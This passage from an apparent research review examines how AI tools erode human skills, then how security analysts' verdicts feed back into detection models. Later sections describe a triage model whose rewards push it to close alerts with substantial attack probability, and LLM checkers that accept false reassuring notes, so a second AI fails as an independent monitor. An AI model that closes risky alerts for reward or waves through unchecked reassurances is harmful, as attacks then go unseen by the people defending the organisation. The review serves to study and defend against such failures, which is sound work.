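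The inexperienced doctors did better with the tool and kept part of the gain after its removal, at least in the raw figures. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates, so the doctors who found more polyps carried more weight in the later figure. The gain almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors. The patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make doctors more likely to find polyps.

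Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the trial found neither learning nor deskilling. But on average, about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and the inexperienced doctors might have improved over that time without any tool. If so, their unchanged performance could mean that the tool slowed their learning. The trial could not test this because it had no group of similar doctors who worked without AI throughout.

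The second study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it put AI tools in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 examinations with the tool and 2,356 similar ones without it. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no clear change.

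The matching didn't remove every difference between the patients. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and in 0.7% of those examined with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group attribute this mainly to unmeasured differences, since the cancers were too large for the tool to have helped much in finding them. Unmeasured differences could also affect the result on deskilling. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

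Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the Polish one to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harmful effect on them may have worn off. If so, reduced effort would explain the Polish decline better than forgetting. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided results did not decline. Other possible explanations include chance, patient mix and the sudden rise in workload at the Polish centres.

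### Accountants and airline pilots

The colonoscopy tools were new, and doctors still had regular practice without them. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm where, for more than a decade, software had done much of the fixed-asset accounting, which includes calculating how much value equipment loses each year. When the firm withdrew the software, its accountants found they could no longer do the work properly themselves.

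According to the study, the accountants relied on the software because it worked, so they paid less attention to what it did, checked its output less and stopped maintaining their own knowledge. As their knowledge faded, they had more reason to rely on the software. Neither they nor their managers noticed the loss while the software was running, which makes the case relevant to a team whose tool seldom fails.

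The evidence is qualitative. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, and the study had no comparison group. Over such a long period, some of the accountants had probably joined after it was introduced and never learnt the manual work, so the case may combine deskilling with never-skilling. The software also followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense. The study therefore shows that an organisation can lose a skill without noticing, but it does not measure how much skill each accountant lost or how often this happens elsewhere.

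Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of its automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

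Pilots who reported more mind-wandering while the automation was flying also did worse on these thinking tasks. Margondai and colleagues describe this as automation increasing mind-wandering, but the study found only an association. Pilots who were less able to begin with may also have been more prone to mind-wandering.

The pilots had no earlier test results for comparison, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Hand-flying may also decline. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a later study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Still, the contrast that Casner and colleagues found is consistent with research on skill decay, which shows larger average losses on cognitive tasks. Pilots' continued ability to land by hand is therefore weak evidence that analysts would keep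 their skills.

Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The answers describe how people see their own work and may reveal worry about losing skill. They cannot replace a test of performance without the tool, which the survey did not include.

### People who learn with a tool

Studies of learning are easier to interpret in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the tool, but most of these studies last less than a day.

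Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group that had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group that didn't, and the largest gap was on debugging questions. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

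One likely reason is that the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. Engineers who handed most of the coding to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain the code or the underlying ideas averaged 65% or more, close to the group that had worked without AI. But these subgroups were small, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the better engineers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so the study didn't test whether the gap would last or close after a few weeks of ordinary work.

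Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested the effect of a tool's design. Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics over four sessions, with classes randomly assigned to three groups. The first group had only their books and notes. The second also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had books, notes and a tutor based on the same model that gave hints instead of answers.

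| Condition | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Both tools seemed to work well when judged only by practice scores. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer, and they did not realise afterwards that they had learnt less. The tutor removed this harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those with books and notes, even though their practice scores had risen hugely.

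The hints may not fully explain the tutor's better results. The tutor also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot worked out its own answers and got only about half of them right. Some of the harm could therefore have come from students learning wrong methods, the mis-skilling described earlier. Both tools also differ from security products, whose makers usually design them to finish the work quickly.

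*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result from an experiment with logic puzzles. The team recruited 150 American graduates online and analysed the results of 124. Each puzzle required them to put six objects in order by following five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could press a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the correct position of one object. This carried a small points penalty in one group and a larger one in the other.

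In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had had no help. All three groups placed more objects correctly per minute than in the first phase. The gain was 1.95 for the group that had had no help, 1.66 for the group that had had expensive help and 1.32 for the group that had had cheap help. The difference in gains between the no-help and cheap-help groups passes only a lenient statistical test.

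Comparing the randomly assigned groups suggests a modest loss of speed once help was gone. The paper's abstract emphasises a larger difference, between people who had asked for help and everyone else. Once help was gone, those who had asked for it placed 3.42 objects a minute, compared with 3.86 for the rest. This comparison is less reliable because people weren't randomly assigned to ask for help. Of the 82 people who could ask, 33 never did, and those who did may have found the puzzles harder from the start.

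Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of the 20 minutes working before asking for help improved slightly more. The number of requests for help did not predict improvement. In their model, one more minute of independent work is associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. This is also a correlation, since people chose when to ask.

### People who kept their gains

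The main evidence on the other side comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI tool suggested replies during customer chats, based on patterns in the chats of the company's best agents. Agents could use, edit or ignore each suggestion. With the tool, they solved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the gain was considerably larger among new and less skilled agents.

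The tool sometimes broke down without warning. During these outages, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer and those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that they had learnt from the tool, since agents who had only copied its suggestions should have returned to their old speed during an outage.

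Because the outages were unplanned, agents couldn't choose easy work for the days without AI. But outages can disrupt other things, and handling time is an incomplete measure of skill. An agent may deal quickly with a common complaint and still be unable to tell when an AI suggestion is wrong. The agents found out within minutes whether an answer had worked, because the customer replied, whereas an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may not hear about it for months.

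*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that also found no harm after the AI was removed. Participants had to find the root cause of a problem, some of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions about the task and their proposed cause without AI. Earlier use of the assistant did not lower these scores, and it modestly raised them among less educated participants. However, the questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they could score well by remembering an AI-assisted answer without being any better at the next problem. The paper describes the result as short-run performance, not lasting skill.

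Evidence on older tools is also somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators improved their mathematical skills. But pupils with a calculator still have to decide which calculation to do, while today's AI agents can also choose the steps, so these findings may not apply to them.

### Why the results differ

No study has varied all the likely causes at once, so any explanation has to come from comparing studies with very different tasks.

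| Study | Use before the test | Tool's part in the work | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months, on some days | Marks growths as the doctor looks | Lower than before |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | Up to three years, on some days | Marks growths as the doctor looks | Maintained |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Usually 100 or more examinations | Marks growths as the doctor looks | No clear change |
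| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | More than ten years | Does the calculations | Accountants struggled |
| Shen and Tamkin | One session | Writes or explains code on request | Lower than without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Four sessions | Gives answers on request | Lower than without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Four sessions | Gives hints | Same as without AI |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap help | 20 minutes | Reveals part of the answer on request | As accurate, but slower |
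| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Weeks or months | Suggests replies | Better than before |

What people can learn from a tool probably depends on what it shows them. The support agents saw complete examples of good replies and could reuse them later. The accountants saw results and had little reason to study how the software had produced them. Wu and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which the effects of AI depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention. But an explanation helps only if the person works through it. The engineers could have their assistant explain its code at any time, and many still learnt little.

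**Who attempts the task first** may matter, and the evidence for this is somewhat better. The pupils with the tutor had to take the next step themselves, and they avoided the loss that the pupils with the chatbot suffered. The puzzle experiment also supports this, because time spent on independent work predicted improvement better than the number of requests for help. But neither study isolates the order of work. The tutor differed from the chatbot in other ways, and the puzzle solvers decided for themselves how long to try. A fairer test would give everyone the same AI answer but have half of them write down their own answer first.

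Prior expertise affects how much skill people can lose. A beginner who lets a tool do the work may never build the skill, as the engineers' quiz scores suggest. But beginners also have the most to gain from good examples, as the support agents did. The junior patent lawyers fall between these cases, since they drafted better with AI but showed no average gain without it.

The evidence on experts is mixed. In Poland, detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, but in Japan the doctors who improved were those with high initial rates. Experts may avoid losing skill if they ignore the tool, as some of the experienced Norwegian doctors perhaps did, but then they don't benefit from it either.

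Length of exposure should matter if forgetting is the cause, since forgetting takes time. The accountants had more than a decade to lose their skill, and they are the clearest case of people who could no longer do the work. But the three-year Japanese study found no decline, while the three-month Polish one did. The amount of practice people still get without the tool may matter more. Doctors at both the Polish and the Japanese centres continued to examine patients unaided, while the accountants apparently did not do the calculations by hand. A loss that appears within minutes or weeks is more likely to reflect lower effort or a missed chance to learn than forgetting.

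*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes separating these causes by introducing a tool to teams in random order. Every team would eventually receive it, but at any given date some would have used it longer than others. Researchers could then compare unaided performance on similar cases while allowing for changes that affect everyone, such as the suspension of Polish screening. They would also measure each person's expertise beforehand and record how much they practised and how much they relied on the tool. Some people, also chosen at random, would get extra training to replace the practice they had lost. If they kept their unaided performance while the others declined, lost practice would be the likely cause of the decline.

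## How tool decay and skill loss hide each other in a security team

A security team relies on its analysts to notice when a detection tool decays. If the analysts are losing skill, they miss more of the tool's errors, and those errors go into the records the team uses to judge and retrain it. The tool can also hide the analysts' decline, because it determines which cases they see.

### What is known about security analysts

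Researchers have looked for skill loss in other professions by testing people without their usual tool, but no such test of security analysts appears to have been published. The available studies cover what analysts think of AI, what they ask it and how they work with it.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red-team members (who test defences by attacking them) and six managers or security chiefs. They gave each participant definitions of five risks of language models and asked how likely and how serious each was. Participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview. They blamed it mainly on human factors, such as inexperience, tiredness, time pressure and the persuasiveness of a coherent explanation. A few admitted they didn't always check the model's output. One manager predicted that analysts would skip a review because the model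 had been right so far, then skip another, until the model was making decisions that nobody had meant to hand over.

Model drift worried participants much less. Almost all linked it to changing threats, but they generally considered it manageable, and one security chief thought attacks had stayed largely the same over the past five to ten years. Participants also said they always used up-to-date models. But a newer model helps only if it catches what the old one missed, and a team needs skilled analysts to find that out. The interviewers asked about each risk separately, so the ratings don't show whether participants had considered how over-reliance might hide drift.

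Some of the remedies the participants proposed were already in use. One engineer's experienced colleagues cross-checked the model's output by hand, and another engineer gave the model small, specific tasks. Others were mostly ideas, including regular awareness training and a second model to check the first. Nearly everyone mentioned grounding the model's answers in retrieved documents, but only one had done it. Most wanted language models to err towards false alarms. Many also wanted the model to give reasons and sources, though others pointed out that it can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

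Participants also disagreed about who should use the models. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot the errors, which conflicts with the view that language models help junior staff most. One company uses a language model to train new employees in an office with high turnover. At another, juniors can ask a model their questions instead of asking senior colleagues. The first company reports much faster onboarding, but that doesn't show that the new employees could investigate an alert without the model.

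These are opinions from volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, who were probably more interested in language models than most of their colleagues. Presenting a list of risks may also have made those risks seem more important.

Usage logs are more objective. Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% about writing or editing text. About 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, though some analysts became regular users. Analysts averaged only about seven queries a month each, too few to replace much practice. But juniors learn to work out what unfamiliar commands do by practising, and the logs can't show whether an analyst could have found the answer alone.

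Other research leaves the same gap. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues spent six months building language-model tools with a company's security staff, who were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that suggests what information to check during an investigation. The assistant improved simulated analysts' decisions, although in a few cases accepting its suggestion led to a worse one. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that AI could eliminate the routine work that trains future experts, but its evidence of deskilling comes from other fields, such as medicine.

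Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts that 75% of security operations teams will experience erosion in their basic analysis skills by 2030. *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (Nation Thailand, 2025), by Gartner analyst Pete Shoard, gives the forecast but doesn't explain how Gartner reached the figure. "Erosion" could mean anything from a slight decline to an inability to work without the tool, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Shoard also expects expertise to become concentrated at vendors and outsourced providers. A company that lacks its own experts might then have to rely on a tool's vendor to report the tool's failures.

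For intelligence agencies, the case rests on argument rather than data. A language model can suggest hypotheses and frame a problem before the analyst has formed a view, so it may influence her reasoning earlier than an alert filter would. Junior analysts learn judgement through discussions with mentors, and they may also have fewer of these discussions. Agencies could record which parts of an assessment came from AI and which prompts produced them. They could also require dissenting analyses, use several models, teach analysts the limits of AI, and review cases in which AI contributed to a mistake.

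### How analysts' verdicts become the tool's labels

A team that retrains its own tool will usually treat the analyst's verdict on an investigation as the correct label, but the analyst has often seen the tool's output before deciding. At the university security centre that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts usually reused the AI agent's output in their closing reports. They could check the evidence, so they may not have deferred to the agent, but a model trained on those reports would learn partly from another model's text.

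Alerts that the tool closes get no verdict at all. Suppose the team counts them as harmless when it retrains. For any group of similar alerts, the training data will then show

recorded share of attacks = q × d × a

Here q is the true share of attacks in the group, d is the share of those attacks that the tool passes to analysts, and a is the share of passed attacks that analysts confirm. The formula assumes that analysts never mistake a harmless alert for an attack. For the example team as a whole, d × a = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so 14 or 15 of every 100 attacks enter the training data as harmless.

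Analysts' errors can spoil a tool that was working well. Suppose the tool sends a group of similar emails to analysts only if it estimates that at least 5% of them are attacks, and the true share is 8%. The tool correctly sends the whole group. If analysts confirm 90% of the attacks, the recorded share is 7.2% and the retrained tool keeps sending these emails. But if analysts have come to accept an AI agent's reports that such emails are harmless, they might confirm only half of the attacks. The recorded share is then 4%, so the retrained tool closes them all without review. Because nobody now investigates these emails, the recorded share in new data falls to zero, and each retraining reinforces the mistake.

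Leaving closed alerts out of the training data only partly solves the problem. The team no longer labels missed attacks as harmless without looking at them, but the new model gets no examples of the cases the old one closed, and it still learns from the analysts' wrong verdicts.

The same records can make a bad tool look perfect. A manager might estimate the detection rate by dividing the number of confirmed attacks that the tool passed to analysts by the number of all confirmed attacks. If analysts see only what the tool passes to them, they can confirm only those attacks, so the result is always 100%, even if the tool misses nine attacks in ten.

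Past verdicts can influence a tool even without retraining. One security chief suggested to Thurner and colleagues that a language model could compare each new alert with earlier ones and recommend the same response. If an analyst had wrongly closed a similar alert, the model could then recommend closing the new one too. None of the study's participants reported using such a system.

### Models retrained on outcomes they influenced

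The best evidence for this loop comes from hospitals, and most of it is simulated. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that a patient is dying. Doctors believe the prediction and switch her to palliative care, which may hasten her death. Her record then seems to confirm the prediction, and the next model learns from it.

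Adam (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop with real intensive-care data and measured how much false alarms increased at different levels of trust in the model. AUC, the usual summary score, was misleading when a loop was present, and the false alarm rate was more reliable. Adjusting the existing model as new cases arrived made it more vulnerable to the loop than refitting it on all the data. One proposed remedy is to discard cases whose labels are probably wrong.

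The loop produced more false alarms in these simulations, but in a security team it might produce more missed attacks, because the tool closes most alerts and nobody checks the closed ones. The hospital studies therefore support the mechanism but can't predict the size of the effect in security.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) used records of 130,000 critical-care admissions to simulate several ways models can damage their own data. Gotkine's *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, at a fixed detection rate of 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a model correctly clears. Even the smallest of these losses would raise the example team's false alarm rate from 9.1% to about 17%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially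 unreliable over time* (2023) adds that a model may impair other models that use the same health records.

The cause in this simulation was successful treatment, not deference. If a model flags a patient as at risk of dying and doctors save her, her record shows that she survived, and a later model trained on it may rate similar patients as low risk. A security team could make the same error if it locked a stolen account in time and then recorded the alert as harmless because no damage followed. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends tracking the people affected by a model's predictions. A security team could likewise record with each label whether the analyst had already seen the tool's verdict and what action followed.

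Replacing the old model doesn't remove its influence from the data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a risk score that has guided decisions has also affected the outcomes on which its successor trains. The new model's estimates can then be wrong once the old score is retired.

People's responses to a tool also affect its measured performance. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which some patients received extra treatment because of a model's warnings. As the treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's scores fell sharply, even though its predictions were as good as before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes the opposite case, where a model's scores stay high while its use harms patients.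 A team therefore needs to know how people acted on a tool's output before it can interpret the scores.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses models that learn directly from their own labels. In each round, people label m new cases, the current model labels another k, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. This retraining can make a model more accurate while increasing its bias. If the example team counts the alerts its tool closes as harmless, m is 1,000 and k is 9,000 each month, so the tool supplies nine labels in ten. The team is also in a worse position than the analysis assumes, because its analysts label only the alerts the tool passes to them instead of a random sample of all cases.

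*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) examines retraining after a model has entered clinical use and suggests removing outcomes that the model may have influenced. A security team that did this strictly would have few labels left, mainly from random audits, seeded cases and outside reports.

### Why the count of confirmed attacks is ambiguous

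Suppose the example team's tool falls from detecting 95% of attacks to 85%, while its analysts fall from confirming 90% of detected attacks to 80%. In a month with 100 attacks, the team used to confirm about 86 (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and now confirms 68 (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). But a month with 80 attacks and no decline in the tool or the analysts would also produce about 68 confirmed attacks (80 × 0.855 = 68.4). A decline in only the tool or only the analysts could also produce that number.

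| What happened | Real attacks | Tool's detection rate | Share analysts confirm | Attacks confirmed | Attacks missed | Alerts in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 100 | 95% | 90% | 86 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Tool and analysts both worse | 100 | 85% | 80% | 68 | 32 | 990 |
| Only the tool worse | 100 | 76% | 90% | 68 | 32 | 981 |
| Only the analysts worse | 100 | 95% | 72% | 68 | 32 | 1,000 |
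| Fewer attacks, no decay | 80 | 95% | 90% | 68 | 12 | 983 |

The team knows only the number of confirmed attacks and the length of the queue. In the last four rows, the queue differs by at most 19 alerts, less than its usual random variation of about 30. Analysts also confirm about 7% of alerts as attacks in each of those rows. A manager cannot tell from these figures whether the team is missing 12 attacks a month or 32, or whether to repair the tool or retrain the staff.

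If attacks arrive independently, the number confirmed will typically vary by about nine from month to month by chance, so a fall of 18 is suspicious but not conclusive. A busy period could also hide the decline completely. If the number of attacks rose to 126 while both rates fell, the team would still confirm about 86, as in a normal month, but it would miss 40 instead of 14.

Measuring the analysts' rate separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because they see only the attacks the tool passes to them. Suppose the analysts confirm 95% of familiar attacks and 60% of new ones. If the tool passes 80 familiar attacks and 15 new ones, they confirm 76 + 9 = 85 of the 95, or 89%. The tool then decays and closes ten of the new attacks. The analysts now confirm 76 + 3 = 79 of 85, or 93%. Their rate has risen with no gain in skill because the tool has removed most of the attacks they find difficult.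 A modest loss of skill over the same period could leave the rate unchanged.

### A triage test with known attacks

Canale's simulation, described earlier, shows how the analysts' queue changes when a language model closes some of the alerts from an earlier detection stage.

| | Before the model | With Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | With Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
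| Share of remaining alerts that were real | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Share of all 73 attacks still with an alert | 53% | 30% | 37% |
| Detected attacks that lost every alert | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |

Analysts would have noticed the 90% fall in false alarms, but not the loss of 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. Nearly nine in ten alerts in their queue would have been real, which would have given them good reason to trust the model more.

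Of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, flash-lite closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. If a team counted closed alerts as harmless, all of these would go into the next training set with the wrong label, and retraining would reinforce the errors.

Canale did better by limiting what the model could decide. In his complete system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it reported high confidence. In three simulated periods, the earlier stages found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on the model, which left at least one alert open for each. But in three new periods, it closed every alert for four attacks. The rules also can't help analysts catch attacks that the earlier stages miss. The complete system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale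 hadn't used to tune its rules.

Training can push a model towards closing alerts even when every label is correct. Canale trained a small model to triage alerts by rewarding its decisions:

| Decision | Alert is harmless | Alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | +1 | −1 |
| Send it to an analyst | 0 | +0.5 |

If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing the alert earns (1 − p) − p on average, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4, so the model does best by closing even an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. Before this stage of training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't trained on. Afterward, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs, some with modified rewards. Canale thinks the rewards may explain the increase, but he couldn't test this directly.

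All these figures come from a simulated company with unusually complete logs, and no human analysts took part. They show that a cleaner queue can hide missed attacks, but the loss at a real company could be much larger or smaller.

### Whether a second AI gives an independent check

Some practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues suggested using a second model to check the first. The benefit depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the example team's tool has decayed and wrongly closes 15 attacks a month, and a second AI reviews everything it closed. If the second AI catches 85% of attacks regardless of what the first one missed, only two or three attacks get past both. If the attacks the first tool missed are also hard for the second, and it catches only 30% of them, ten or eleven get past. An independent second AI with the same false alarm rate as the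 first tool would also send about 820 harmless alerts back to the analysts, nearly doubling their queue.

Two models may share mistakes because they learnt from similar data, or because both trained on the team's own faulty labels. The second model may also accept the first one's output as correct. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with language models that check computer code for security flaws. It used pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one in which a programmer had fixed it. Each model read a function together with notes from an automatic analysis tool. Some notes were true, some falsely listed a missing safety check as present, and others falsely listed an existing check as missing. The study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors.

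False reassurances misled the models much more easily than false alarms did. DeepSeek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they were falsely reassuring. The drop was 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances.

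When Liu and Gao asked the model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually have caught both. The main problem was therefore that it didn't check claims that something was safe. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, flagged most functions regardless of the notes, so neither kind of false note changed its verdicts much.

Telling a model to be more careful did not reliably help. Rewording the reassurances as claims to verify raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy on the affected functions from 64% to 82% in the first set, but the gain in a second set was only seven points and could have been chance. It worked better to have one call to the model check each note against the code, then have a second call judge the function with any refuted notes clearly marked. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false reassurance from 54% to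 66%. For another model, Qwen-plus, the gain was about six points and could also have been chance.

Liu and Gao studied code and made up the false notes themselves, so the percentages may not apply to security alerts. But a second AI that reviews closed alerts could have a similar problem if it reads the first tool's explanation, for example that the activity was a routine backup, because most of the models in the study tended not to check such reassurances. The second AI would probably be more independent if it judged the raw records before seeing the explanation. In one of Liu and Gao's development tests, however, models that gave a verdict before reading the notes were only slightly better at resisting false reassurance. A team would therefore need to test its own pair of models on seeded attacks and count how many of the first model's misses the second one catches.

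### When the loop does not form

The label loop depends on the tool and its users supplying most of the labels, so it is weaker where an outside event soon reveals the truth. If a bank's fraud model approves a payment with a stolen card, the cardholder may see the charge and dispute it. The bank then gets a correct label for a case its model missed and no analyst examined. Victims also learn of a ransomware attack, because the attacker demands payment. A spy who copies files, however, has good reason to avoid alerting the victim.

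Even in fraud, outside events correct only some errors. Customers overlook small charges and may report others weeks later. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent unless the customer complains. So the bank may have good labels for approved payments, while its labels for blocked payments still depend on the model and the analysts.

Retraining tends to help when the labels don't depend on the tool. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. From 2018 to 2023, the original model averaged an AUROC of 0.875, while a version retrained every six months averaged 0.893. The simulation used past records, so the model's predictions couldn't have influenced who was admitted. Monthly retraining also usually helped on the malware collection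 BODMAS, whose labels didn't depend on Canale's model.

The loop also can't form if nobody feeds the team's verdicts back into the tool, whether through retraining or as examples for it to consult. The tool may still decay, and the analysts may still lose skill without noticing, as the accountants did with software that followed fixed rules. Teams that buy their tool should find out whether the vendor retrains it on customers' verdicts. If the vendor does, one company's analysts could pass their mistakes on to other companies' tools.

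## How to test whether analysts can still work without the tool

To find out whether analysts could manage without an AI tool, a team has to test them without it. The team's routine figures measure only how well the analysts and the tool perform together. For example, an analyst with an AI agent might close 20 alerts a day instead of 12 and catch 90% of the attacks she sees instead of 85%. Over the same period, the share she could catch alone might fall from 85% to 70%, and her manager's dashboard would not show the drop.

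Output, speed and satisfaction can each improve without any gain in skill. Riva and colleagues describe a randomised study of 117 university students in which ChatGPT raised essay scores, but the students who used it did not learn clearly more than the others or apply their knowledge better elsewhere. They also note that AI-suggested replies made the most skilled customer-support agents slightly faster, but their work got slightly worse. In the survey of professional writers by Varanasi and colleagues, those who saw AI as both a collaborator and a rival reported high productivity and worked to maintain their skills, but they were less satisfied than those who saw it mainly as a collaborator. Staff may therefore report lower satisfaction with a way of working that keeps them in practice.

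Riva and colleagues recommend assessing people separately from people working with AI. For individuals, they suggest measuring unaided performance, retention (whether a skill lasts), transfer (whether it extends to new kinds of cases) and error detection. Measuring all four takes more than one test.

### A baseline before the tool arrives

Before the team switches the tool on, each analyst investigates a set of past cases with known answers, some of them harmless. The team records each verdict, the reasons for it and the time taken. When the team tests the analysts again later, each gets a different set of similar difficulty, so nobody can do well by remembering the first. If half the analysts start with one set and half with the other, an accidental difference in difficulty won't look like a change in skill.

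Measuring a baseline takes a few hours of each analyst's time, plus the time of an experienced colleague who prepares the cases. Without a baseline, a poor result later could mean that an analyst has declined or that she was never good at the task. The studies of accountants and airline pilots had this problem. A team that already uses a tool can still test its analysts now and measure any further decline, but it can't recover the missing baseline. If it kept the records, it may be able to compare junior analysts' results with those of earlier recruits who had worked for the same length of time.

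The marking also has to stay the same. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the annual tests for airport officers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The share who passed at the first attempt dipped in 2010, when TSA staff took over the marking from an outside contractor and were less flexible. It rose by a similar amount in 2015, after the TSA allowed up to two practice runs before the scored attempt. TSA officials attributed both changes to how the tests worked, so neither is good evidence of a change in skill. A team can guard against changes in marking by asking its assessors to mark some old answers again without knowing when analysts wrote them.

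### Seeded cases in live work

The seeded cases that test a tool can also test the people who use it, but the team then has to make sure they reach the analysts' queue even if the tool would have closed them. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, describe a free system that does this with network attacks:

1. The team keeps a library of recorded attack traffic, sorted by the stage of attack, such as scanning for targets or breaking in.
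2. The software joins several recordings into a complete attack and changes the network addresses to match the organisation's own.
3. It replays the attack into the sensors of the live security operations centre, or into a separate "shadow" network that carries recorded everyday traffic.
4. It compares the analyst's report with the known details of the attack.

Rosso and colleagues tested the method on 124 students, who worked in 63 small groups with a real centre's software and had 50 minutes to find two attacks. Some groups had the default alert rules. For the others, the researchers removed the rules that flagged minor policy violations, which left 14% fewer active rules. The harder attack was reported by 55% of the groups with fewer rules and 28% of the rest, so the method can detect a fairly small change in working conditions. But the experiment did not compare people with different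 levels of skill. The students also knew there would be at least one attack and earned a bonus for finding it, whereas analysts on an ordinary shift expect most alerts to be harmless.

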